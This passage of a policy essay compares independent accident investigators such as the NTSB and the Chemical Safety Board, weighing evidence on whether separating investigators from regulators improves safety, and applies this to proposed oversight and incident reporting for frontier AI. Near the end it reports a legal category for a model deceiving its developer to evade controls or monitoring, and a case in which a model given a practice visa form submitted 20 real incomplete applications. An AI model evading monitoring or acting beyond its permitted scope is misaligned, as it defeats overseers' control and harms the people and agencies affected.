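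2. Twice a year, the verifier reports to CAISI on whether the developer is following its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. It also recommends corrections.
3. The developer has 30 days to tell CAISI what it has done or will do, and must include the verifier's signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days, and the developer has another seven to respond.
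5. CAISI can order extra audits and refer matters to the attorney general. Breaches of the transparency rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

The developer would therefore have a duty to answer, like the Department of Energy's, but mostly in private. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries that combine findings from different audits. The draft gives up most of the public pressure on developers in order to protect trade secrets and security. It is also unclear whether a developer could reject a correction and carry on. CAISI would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and the answer would depend largely on how strict those rules were.

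Letting developers choose their verifiers creates a conflict of interest. A licensed verifier could see a company's records without the company's goodwill, but a strict one could still lose the contract to a more lenient rival. The draft has some good defences against this. Applicants must demonstrate that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. CAISI must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have lacked acceptable protection against catastrophe. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, provided CAISI is willing to close down a firm that several large developers depend on.

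Most early criticism concerned a different part of the draft, which would override state laws on AI development. Cybersecurity Dive reported that safety advocates, labour groups and Democrats objected to it, while some Republicans thought the regulation itself would hamper innovation.

The draft would also turn CAISI from a pure assessor into something closer to a regulator. It would license the verifiers, approve their methods and read their reports. If a model with a favourable audit then caused a disaster, CAISI would have its own decisions to defend, so it would be badly placed to investigate. Some bills on AI incidents would give that job to a separate body.

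## What independent investigation has done for safety

It can be hard to tell whether a separate investigator saves lives, even from the NTSB's almost sixty years of accident investigations, which should offer some of the best evidence. The NTSB told Congress in its report for 2025 that its full impact can be difficult to quantify because it measures success by injuries and deaths that do not occur.

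People who credit the agency with making transport safer often run three claims together:

- Investigations find the causes of accidents.
- Regulators and companies change their rules and practices because of what investigators find.
- An investigator outside the regulator gets better results than one inside it.

There is good evidence that investigations find causes and lead to changes, though the changes can take decades. There is much weaker evidence that separating investigators from regulators improves the results, and the two-headed model depends on that claim.

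### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 descending in bad weather towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had gone down to 1,800 feet about 25 miles from the airport, where the approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet.

The NTSB found much more than the simple pilot error that seemed to explain the accident, according to the FAA's later account, *Boeing 727-231*. The controller had cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport without giving an altitude limit. The pilots expected a controller to mention any limit that applied, and they believed he was still watching them on radar. He had stopped monitoring them and thought they were navigating for themselves. On the way down, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum altitude, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it.

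The NTSB held the crew primarily responsible. It also criticised the FAA for failing to resolve confusion over air traffic terminology that the agency had known about for several years. Even after a thorough investigation, the board members disagreed about how to divide responsibility between the pilots and the controllers.

One way to check investigators' explanations is to see whether a type of accident becomes rarer after someone fixes the supposed cause. TWA 514 was a case of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger. This was then the dominant kind of airline accident.

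### Ground-proximity warning

A ground-proximity warning system measures an aircraft's height above the ground directly below and tells the pilots to pull up if that height is shrinking too fast. Most airliners did not have one in 1974. The FAA required it on large airliners that December. The FAA's account and *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), an undergraduate history thesis at Drew University, both present the rule as a result of the NTSB's 14 recommendations on the crash of TWA Flight 514.

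The dates do not support that version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1971 | The NTSB recommends developing a ground-proximity warning device for use on approach |
| December 1971 | The NTSB asks the FAA to require one on every airliner |
| 1 December 1974 | TWA 514 crashes |
| Later in December 1974 | The FAA issues its rule, with a deadline of December 1975 |
| February 1975 | The NTSB welcomes the rule and asks for an additional alarm |
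| End of 1976 | All major airlines comply, after the FAA extends the deadline |

The Flight Safety Foundation confirms that the FAA ordered the equipment before the NTSB issued its report on the crash. The FAA had also published a proposal before adopting the rule, so it was almost certainly working on the rule before TWA 514 took off, though the crash may have sped up its adoption.

The NTSB still deserves some of the credit, because of its earlier investigations. The FAA had answered one recommendation by pointing to its 1968 rule on altitude alerts, which tell pilots that they are approaching a height they have selected. The NTSB objected that these devices did not show how close the ground was on final approach. After investigating another accident, the NTSB (1971) then asked for warning equipment on all airliners. In the background to its later rule, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System*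 (2000), the FAA attributes the 1974 requirement to a series of studies and to NTSB recommendations.

The NTSB (1975) wanted to add an alarm that would sound when an aircraft sank below the correct path to the runway. More than half of the major airline accidents in the previous five years had happened during the approach. The FAA later included this warning in its standard for the equipment.

The NTSB (1992) said its statistics indicated that the warning equipment had reduced the number of crashes into terrain among US airlines, and that many crews had reported warnings that prevented an accident. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority saw signs of a fall in these crashes in the United States but not worldwide, and suggested that this might be because some countries did not meet the international standards on fitting the equipment. The comparison is informative but rough, because countries that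 did not require the equipment may have differed in other ways too.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. According to the FAA's account of TWA 514, the original system and its successor helped to cut the rate from one such accident in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Learmount, in *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*, reports a hundredfold reduction since 1975 for large jets registered in those regions. That estimate came from Don Bateman, who developed the system and was chief engineer at its manufacturer, Honeywell. The FAA also made other changes after TWA 514, including to how controllers gave altitude limits and how their radar alerted them to aircraft at the wrong height. The warning system probably prevented many crashes, but it should not get credit for the whole decline.

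### The improvements that came late

The FAA responded less well to a later problem with the equipment. In 1978 a Boeing 727 crashed into Escambia Bay in Florida after its crew misunderstood a "pull up" warning. They thought they were only descending too fast, so they slowed the descent. In 1979 the NTSB asked the FAA to require warnings that stated the reason for the alert, and the FAA refused almost eight years later.

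In 1989 a Boeing 707 flew into a ridge in the Azores, killing all 144 people on board. The crew had heard only "pull up", six and a half seconds before impact, and apparently did not react at once. They needed to climb only about 100 feet to clear the ridge. According to the NTSB, a newer warning system could have begun alerting them as much as 28 seconds before impact.

The FAA also left small turboprops out of its early rules because it thought they could climb away from danger more easily. In 1986, the NTSB asked it to include those with ten or more seats. The FAA then commissioned a study of past crashes, described in its *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1992). The study found that a warning system might have prevented 16 of the 25 accidents that had enough data to judge. The FAA issued its rule in March 1992 and gave operators two years to comply. By then, the NTSB had told it about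 six more commuter crashes that killed 63 people.

The most important improvement came after an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The old system detected only the ground beneath the aircraft, so its warning came too late. A newer one compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain ahead. The NTSB had described something similar as a future possibility in 1992, and after Cali it asked the FAA to test the new equipment and require it if it worked. Two studies for the FAA concluded that the equipment could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the terrain crashes they analysed. The FAA made it compulsory in 2000.

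These studies reconstruct what warnings a crew would have received, so they cannot prove that every crew would have responded in time. Still, the evidence is about as good as case histories can provide, because investigators repeatedly identified a specific weakness, engineers fixed it, and crashes of that kind became less common.

### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically stops or slows a train before it can hit another train, derail from excessive speed, enter a work zone without permission or run through a switch left in the wrong position. The NTSB's interest in it began after two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969. The collision killed four people and injured 43, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019).

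The NTSB recommended train control after investigating the crash and kept recommending it for half a century. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* describes how the agency identified the same pattern in one accident after another and put the technology on its Most Wanted List, a public list of its main priorities. But Congress did not require train control until 2008, according to Progressive Railroading. A few weeks earlier, a commuter train had collided with a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Congress set a deadline of 2015 and extended it twice, eventually to the end of 2020, as Fortune (2023) reported.

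By then the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that it believed the system would have prevented. These accidents killed 305 people, and the last was at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. The NTSB closed three of its main recommendations as acceptable, so they count as successes in its acceptance rate even though the change took fifty years.

The NTSB's diagnosis is convincing because investigators found the same weakness in many accidents on different railways. Its influence is harder to judge. Without the NTSB, Congress might not have had a well-supported remedy ready after Chatsworth, but decades of recommendations had not been enough on their own to get it adopted.

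The effect on safety was also smaller than one might expect from the long campaign. According to government figures in Trains, collisions on main lines fell by 91 per cent between 1975 and 2018, before railways had finished installing the system, so something else must explain most of that fall. The 305 deaths over fifty years average about six a year, which helps to explain why the railways and their regulator did not treat an expensive new system as urgent. That average does not show that they were right to wait, because it leaves out the injured and a single passenger train collision can kill dozens of people.

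### How airlines learn from accidents

Case histories can mislead because people remember the recommendations that worked. Statistical studies of many airlines reduce this problem, though they measure learning in general rather than the effect of an independent investigator.

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They found that airlines generally had fewer later accidents if their earlier ones had varied causes. They argued that airlines look harder for explanations when causes vary, whereas after a run of similar events it is easy to settle for blaming the pilot. Specialist airlines were the main ones to benefit. Airlines with more complex operations learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

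*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used US data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each airline's record with its own record at other times, so permanent differences between airlines could not explain the results. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They improved after near misses only when the danger had been obvious (The Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016).

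Both studies support the idea that airlines learn from accidents, including other companies' accidents. Public investigation reports are one plausible way for that knowledge to spread. But neither study compared airlines with and without access to such reports, so the lessons might also come from manufacturers, regulators, unions or the news.

The finding on near misses fits the history of TWA 514. Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about it. After the crash, the FAA set up the incident reporting system that NASA now runs. The FAA transferred it to NASA within about a year so that pilots would be more willing to send in reports.

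The FAA voluntarily gave NASA the task of collecting confidential safety reports, which is modest evidence for keeping some safety work away from the regulator. NASA does not investigate crashes, though. Airlines also do much of the safety work themselves. According to Risk & Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*, most flight safety investigators work for airlines, where they review minor incidents and near misses. They are not independent of their employers, but the reports they study vastly outnumber accidents.

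### Accident rates before and after separation

Woolard makes the most direct case that separation itself made flying safer. She combined a database of accidents on scheduled US flights with airline industry traffic figures, covering 1950 to 2024. In the 1960s there were 112 accidents and 2,075 deaths among about a billion passengers. Between 2015 and 2024 there were 16 accidents and 14 deaths among more than eight billion. Deaths per passenger fell by more than 99.9 per cent between the two periods.

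She argues that creating the FAA and an independent NTSB was a "necessary precondition" for this improvement. Airlines might have adopted new technology unevenly without an investigator to find problems and a regulator to impose solutions. She accepts that better engines, materials and aircraft design also contributed, and that the correlation cannot prove governance was the sole cause.

A bigger difficulty is that fatal accidents relative to distance flown were already falling quickly before the NTSB existed, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* shows. Woolard mostly compares total deaths, which can rise even as flying becomes safer if more people fly in larger aircraft.

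| Year | Fatal accidents | Per 100 million aircraft-miles | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 17 | 1.504 | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1965 | 9 | 0.586 | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1970 | 8 | 0.298 | NTSB, inside the Department of Transportation |
| 1975 | 3 | 0.121 | NTSB, fully separate from April |
| 1980 | 1 | 0.034 | NTSB, fully separate |
| 1985 | 7 | 0.193 | NTSB, fully separate |
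| 1990 | 6 | 0.121 | NTSB, fully separate |
| 2000 | 3 | 0.040 | NTSB, fully separate |
| 2010 | 1 | 0.013 | NTSB, fully separate |

The rate fell by 61 per cent between 1960 and 1965, before Congress created the NTSB. By 1975 it was 92 per cent lower than in 1960. Single-year rates fluctuate, as 1980 and 1985 show, but the early fall is too large to be explained by the choice of years.

It is also unclear which year should count as the start of separation. From 1958, the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated accidents as a body separate from the FAA, and the 1967 reform put the investigators into the same department as the FAA. Woolard finds the first sustained fall in deaths between 1970 and 1974, when the investigators were still in that department, which is too early for full independence to explain it.

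### Other reasons flying became safer

Much else changed in the same decades. Jets replaced piston-engined airliners, whose engines failed more often. New radar and computer systems showed controllers each aircraft's identity and altitude, replacing the plastic markers they had moved across a screen by hand. Simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air.

Later safety improvements also overlapped. FlightGlobal's list of probable reasons for better safety includes crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and question one another's decisions, and the routine analysis of flight data to spot risky flying before it causes an accident. Analysts had found a measurable difference in safety between Western airlines that had analyzed flight data this way for many years and those that had not. Since the late 1990s the FAA and the industry have also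 pooled data through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to choose which risks to tackle first.

Subtracting the effects of these changes would understate the NTSB's contribution, because some of them came partly from its work. Crew resource management, for example, developed in response to NTSB reports about failures of teamwork in the cockpit. But psychologists, airlines and the FAA also helped develop it, so crediting the NTSB with all of its benefits would overstate the agency's role.

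Woolard replies that technology cannot be the main explanation, because accident rates stayed high when airlines first introduced jets. But new technology often takes time to become reliable, and the official rates were falling steeply by the early 1960s. Her stronger argument is that somebody had to make every airline adopt the improvements. That mainly shows the value of a regulator, though, which could also act on the findings of its own investigators.

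### Too few accidents to measure

A future reform may not provide a cleaner test, because fatal airline accidents are now so rare that even a large improvement would be hard to detect.

US airlines had 23 fatal accidents between 2001 and 2017, down from 71 between 1983 and 2000, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). At the later rate of about 14 accidents per decade, a reform that reduced the risk by a quarter would lower the expected number to between 10 and 11 if the amount of flying stayed the same.

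But the actual number varies by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, a decade would still have 10 or fewer fatal accidents about 18 per cent of the time if the true average stayed at 14. A good decade would therefore be weak evidence that the reform had worked. Even if researchers knew the old rate exactly, they would need more than 60 years of data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with a conventional statistical test, and so much else would change in that time that the comparison would mean little.

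If the reform halved the risk, the expected number would be seven. Chance alone would produce seven or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time, so researchers might notice a change that large within a decade or two. They would still have to show that nothing else had caused it.

Counting deaths does not help, because one accident can dominate the total. No one died on a scheduled US airline in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. The Potomac collision in January 2025 killed more than four times as many people as Woolard counts for the entire previous decade. Worldwide figures also fluctuate. AviationPros' *IATA Releases 2024 Annual Safety Report* lists seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, up from one the year before. That increase does not show that flying became seven times as dangerous.

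Researchers can get larger numbers by counting near misses or minor accidents. But those counts also rise when people report more, as happened in Denmark, so an investigator that encouraged reporting could appear to have made safety worse.

### Comparing countries and industries

Comparisons between countries are also limited by the small number of accidents. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Carrier Fatality and Injury Rates* covers three North American countries. Over seven years the United States had 27 fatal accidents, or 0.047 for every 100,000 flights, with a margin of error from 0.039 to 0.057. A second country had seven, or 0.066, with a margin from 0.045 to 0.097. The ranges overlap, so the figures do not establish which country was safer, let alone whether its investigator made the difference. The third country had a single fatal accident in four years.

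Woolard argues that Britain confirms the case for separating investigators from regulators, because its safety record also improved as its institutions matured. But Britain's investigators belong to a ministry, so its record is not evidence that an investigator needs to be as independent as the NTSB.

Europe might offer a better test, because its countries set up separate investigators at different times. Researchers could compare how accident rates changed in each country after it did so with the trend in countries that had not yet done so. Nobody seems to have published a convincing study like this, or an evaluation of any board outside the United States that isolates its effect on accident rates. Such a study would probably be inconclusive, because most European countries have so few airline crashes.

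Comparisons between American industries are also hard to interpret, but they show that an independent investigator is not enough to make an industry safe. The NTSB investigates road crashes as well as air accidents, yet around 40,000 people a year die on American roads. It can investigate only a few of those crashes, and its recommendations have to reach millions of drivers instead of a small number of airlines.

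Nuclear power suggests that a separate investigator may not always be necessary. The United States has none for civil reactors, yet no American power reactor has melted down since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But after that accident President Carter appointed an outside commission to investigate both the accident and the regulator's own performance, and it severely criticised the regulator.

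## What an investigator needs around it: the US Chemical Safety Board

The NTSB investigates accidents involving airliners and private light aircraft, and the FAA regulates both, yet airlines are far safer. So an investigator's influence must depend partly on its circumstances, such as how many operators would have to change and how much the public cares. The US Chemical Safety Board is a good test of this, because Congress modeled it on the NTSB and it has struggled for much of its existence.

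### Rules that change with new evidence

Regulators usually write a rule with the evidence they have at the time and then leave it alone. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American exceptions. They use "planned adaptation" for programmes in which someone has committed in advance to reconsider the rule from scratch and someone systematically gathers new evidence for that review.

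Only five of the 32 federal initiatives the researchers examined passed. More than half dropped out because the researchers could not confirm that an agency had carried them out or had changed any substantive rule. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies either changed rules without gathering evidence or gathered it without changing any rules. The car safety regulator published a series of studies on how well its rules had worked, but the staff interviewed knew of no rule it had revised as a result.

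The five that passed cover air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review the science behind its air standards every five years. It has often been late, sometimes starting only after a lawsuit, but over successive reviews it shifted its attention from visible smoke to the much finer particles that do more harm. Aviation has no fixed review schedule, but the NTSB keeps investigators ready, and any accident can reopen a question that the FAA thought it had settled.

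In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. This is only limited support for the two-headed model, because McCray and colleagues do not report how many of the 27 rejected initiatives had the same separation. The separation in the air pollution programme is also largely within a single agency, the EPA.

They also found that the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. Regulators have good reasons to resist it. Companies may not bother to comply with a rule that could soon disappear, a reversal can look like weakness, and reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones. The researchers suspect that companies may prefer even a rule they dislike to one that keeps changing.

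### Airlines and private pilots

Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014), in *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*, asked why the NTSB had more success with some kinds of flying than with others. In 2012 it investigated nearly 1,500 accidents in general aviation, which includes most private flying, and only 27 involving airlines. Yet the general aviation accident rate was roughly 40 times higher, so investigating many accidents was evidently not enough.

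They point to differences in the operators and in how the public reacts to crashes. Four airlines carried a large majority of American passengers, in similar aircraft and with similarly trained pilots, so a few companies could change practice for most passengers. General aviation has tens of thousands of operators, many with little connection to one another. An airline crash also alarms people across the country who had assumed flying was safe, whereas a private pilot has usually accepted the risk, and a fatal private crash may get only local attention. They also credit the NTSB's legal duty to investigate and its public campaigning for its recommendations.

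This comparison isolates the effect of an investigator's surroundings better than most, because the investigator and the regulator are the same on both sides. It is still rough, since airliners have two professional pilots and better equipment and would be safer whoever investigated their crashes. Vascik and colleagues also doubted that the NTSB's methods would suit drones. An airliner takes about ten years to design and may fly for 40, so lessons from a crash stay useful, but a drone can be obsolete within a decade.

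These studies and the history of aviation suggest six conditions that help an investigator to improve safety:

1. a regulator that can act on its advice
2. a steady supply of events to investigate
3. recorded evidence of what happened
4. enough skilled staff
5. companies that all suffer when one of them fails
6. a public that notices when someone ignores the advice

Neither study lists the third or fifth condition, but airlines meet both. Their aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and a crash can frighten passengers away from other airlines too.

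### Seven years without a budget

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of an American company, and Congress worried that something similar could happen in the United States. In 1990 it told the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write rules to prevent chemical accidents, and it created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate those that still happened. Congress modeled the board on the NTSB, according to AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)*. The president nominates up to five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can enter plants and issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to change.

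The board did not open until January 1998. The Clinton administration had decided to do without it and have the EPA and OSHA investigate major accidents together. An explosion at a chemical plant in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers in April 1995, and the two regulators took two and a half years to publish their joint report. Congress then gave the board its first funding. The idea that regulators can do this work themselves is therefore almost as old as the board, and the government briefly tried it.

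### Two regulators

OSHA protects workers, and the EPA protects people and the environment beyond the factory fence. Each has its own rule for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, so the board may have to persuade two agencies to fix one problem. Both must reply to the board's recommendations within 180 days but may refuse to adopt them.

The board's longest disagreement with OSHA has been over combustible dust. Fine particles of sugar, flour, metal or plastic can explode when they hang in the air. In 2006 the board reported that 281 dust fires and explosions had killed 119 people in American workplaces since 1980, and it asked OSHA for a general standard. Less than two years later, a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009, dropped it in 2017, and has never issued one.

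OSHA is slow to act even when it agrees with the CSB. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. The FAA can be slow too, but it can ground a fleet in a day. Neither chemical regulator has a comparably quick way to make every plant replace a bad design.

The board had more success after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers. The board criticised OSHA for doing too few thorough refinery inspections and recommended a national inspection programme, which OSHA started in 2007. It also asked the oil industry's main trade association to write new guidance on where to put trailers, and the association did. An industry standard can partly make up for a slow regulator, at least among companies willing to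 follow it.

Since 1998 the board has issued roughly a thousand recommendations and closed more than four-fifths of them. Like the NTSB's acceptance rate, that figure does not distinguish minor recommendations from major ones.

Some important recommendations remain open. In 2024 the board asked both regulators to require valves that workers can close from a safe distance when a leak is feeding a fire. The lack of such valves had contributed to three disasters in 2019. The recommendations to both agencies were still open more than two years later, when the board renewed its warning in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

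Companies can ignore the board. It complained in October 2026 that Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, had a fatal explosion in 2021, had not answered its letters. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reported that the board sent one of the letters after the company had pleaded guilty to a federal crime connected with the accident. Prosecutors evidently had more influence over the company than the board did.

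### Too few staff, or too many accidents?

There are plenty of chemical accidents to learn from, but for years the board had no reliable way of hearing about them. In 1990 Congress told the board to make companies report serious releases, but the board didn't issue the rule until 2020, after a court ordered it to. Since then companies have reported about 100 events a year that killed or seriously injured someone or caused at least $1 million in damage.

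The board has about 40 to 50 staff, so it fully investigates only a handful of accidents. The GAO criticised it in 2008 for not investigating every accident the law covers. According to AllGov, the board changed its methods in 2010 to also assess smaller accidents with significant consequences.

Relative to the number of accidents, the Chemical Safety Board's staff is not obviously smaller than the NTSB's. The NTSB takes on about three new domestic cases a year per employee, while the Chemical Safety Board has a little over two. But most of the NTSB's cases are light aircraft accidents, and its staff seldom have to visit the scene. Chemical explosions more often require large, unfamiliar investigations. The Chemical Safety Board also has so few people that it can fall badly behind if several experienced investigators leave.

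The lack of flight recorders is a smaller problem than it might seem, because modern plants log temperatures, pressures and valve positions, and companies keep inspection records. In September 2026 the board reported that inadvertently opened valves had let flammable gas flow back into a furnace that exploded in 2025 at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania (gHale, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, 2026). In May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. Investigators found that a contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier (Scripps News, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*, 2026).

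Getting to the evidence can be harder. In 2013 a fire and explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people. Federal agents investigating a possible crime kept the board's investigators away from important parts of the site for weeks, and the board never established what started the fire. The board lacks the legal priority over other agencies that the NTSB has in most investigations.

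### Trouble among the members

The board has caused some of its own problems. Its first chairman gave up the post in 2000 after a dispute with the other members over who controlled the agency. A later chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, resigned in 2015 under pressure from both parties in Congress. Staff had complained of retaliation and poor management, and the board had resisted giving documents to its inspector general. The inspector general's role was slightly awkward because the same office audits the EPA, which the board often criticises.

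From May 2020 until early 2022 the board had only one member. Its quorum rules let her act alone, so it avoided the paralysis of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but unfinished investigations piled up. New members later cleared the backlog. When the White House proposed closing the agency in 2025, three of its five seats were filled, all by Biden nominees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

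Poor leadership did not create the obstacles to the board's influence on regulators. OSHA had already declined to issue a dust standard before the worst of these disputes, and it was no quicker after the board recovered. The leadership problems probably slowed the board's work and lost it friends in Congress.

### The proposals to close it

President Trump's first administration tried every year to end the board's funding, and Congress refused each time. The second administration tried again in May 2025, planning for the board to be "permanently cancelled" by the end of September 2026 (Borst, 2025, *Trump revives efforts to kill Chemical Safety Board*).

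The administration gave saving money as one reason for proposing to eliminate the board. Budget documents quoted in AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) also describe an effort to "redefine the proper role of the Federal Government". The administration's more substantial argument was that the EPA and OSHA already had much of the board's expertise, and that agencies with the authority to make rules should be the ones to propose safety policies. If that last point is right, it counts against the two-headed model anywhere, because an investigator of this kind always lacks the authority to make rules.

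The regulators investigate the same accidents, but for a different purpose. OSHA is mainly looking for breaches of its rules and has six months to issue a citation. It has less reason to ask whether a plant that followed the rules was still dangerous. It also has a conflict of interest when its own inspections were at fault, as at Texas City. The duplication argument is stronger for routine accidents with a familiar cause, where a second federal investigation may add little.

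The board argued for its own closure in a budget request that asked for no money, although experts thought the wording had probably come from the White House, according to EHN's *White House proposal would shut down the nation's top chemical safety agency*. The board's statute, like the NTSB's, says that no other agency may insist on approving its budget request, but this protection did not prevent the request.

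The companies the board investigates wanted to keep it. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, told The Spokesman-Review that it valued the board's work and would lobby for it. The Chlorine Institute was "deeply concerned". An engineer quoted in Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* said people like him learn from the reports and are less likely to repeat the mistakes in them. The United Steelworkers, a union with many members in refineries, has long supported the board. Beth Rosenberg, a former board member, predicted that closing it would mean more explosions and deaths.

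Industry support is good evidence that companies find the board's reports useful, but weaker evidence that the board changes what they do, because companies can easily support an investigator that cannot fine them. They can read its reports and still lobby against the rules it recommends.

The board costs little compared with the damage accidents cause. Shell put the damage from the Monaca accident at $95 million, nearly seven years of the board's budget. Nobody has shown how many accidents the board prevents, but it would not have to prevent many to pay for itself.

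Congress kept the board open. A Senate committee approved $14.4 million for it in July 2025, against $8.2 million in the House bill, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funking*. The final bill provided $14 million and passed both chambers by huge majorities, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The bill also funded several departments, so the votes are weak evidence of how many members cared about the board. The president signed the bill on 23 January 2026, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) announced.

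The White House asked again to close the board in its next budget. OPB (2026) reported that by the end of May 2026 the board was leading an investigation at Longview that its funding might not have lasted long enough to finish. It had also sent investigators to West Virginia that spring after a leak killed two workers and injured dozens of people, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters* (2026).

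In early December 2026, the board is still open, but its funding for the coming year is not settled. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version of the relevant spending bill on 12 November. Until Congress passes a full-year bill, the board depends on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). The Longview investigations were continuing in late November (Occupational Health & Safety, *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident*, 2026).

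### The board and the NTSB compared

| Condition | NTSB, for airline accidents | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator able to act | One main regulator, which can ground aircraft in a day but may delay rules for decades | Two regulators; OSHA's standards have averaged more than seven years |
| Supply of events | Few fatal crashes, but many lesser accidents and incidents | About 100 serious accidents reported a year |
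| Recorded evidence | Crash-resistant recorders, required by law | Plant data and inspection records, which vary in quality |
| Skilled staff | 416 for all kinds of transport | About 40 to 50 |
| Shared losses | A crash can put passengers off flying altogether | Customers seldom stop buying chemicals after an explosion elsewhere |
| Public attention | National, and often lasting | Mostly local, unless many people die |

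No recent president has tried to abolish the NTSB, and its budget is about ten times the board's. The board has more serious accidents than it can investigate and usually finds out what happened, so a shortage of accidents or poor evidence doesn't explain much of this difference.

Public attention and the regulators probably explain more. Millions of voters and most members of Congress fly, and they can easily imagine being on a plane that crashes. The victims of chemical accidents are often workers at a plant most people have never heard of, so OSHA could abandon a dust standard with little political backlash. The EPA's accident-prevention rule alone covers about 12,000 sites, in industries from oil refining to water treatment, so the board's audience is more like general aviation than the airlines. The NTSB's weaker record with private pilots suggests that even a large and respected investigator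 would struggle here.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret. The board may have little influence because it is small, or Congress may keep it small because few voters notice its work. Comparing it with the NTSB also cannot separate the effect of the members' quarrels from that of the board's surroundings, since the board had both from its early years. The NTSB also had a 30-year head start in building a reputation, and there is no way to know whether the board would have had an easier time if Congress had funded it in 1990.

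## Independent investigation of AI incidents

The Chemical Safety Board investigated accidents for more than twenty years before it required companies to report them. By contrast, several governments have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some incidents, but none of them has set up an independent investigator to follow up the reports.

### What developers have to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

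*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The incident report needs to contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

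The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible ways of correcting them, to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The White House started work on a process for reporting AI incidents in October 2026. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models, assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, had found the real form online when the practice copy failed to load and submitted 20 incomplete applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded by saying developers must immediately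 disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Congress has passed no law to back the disclosure demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

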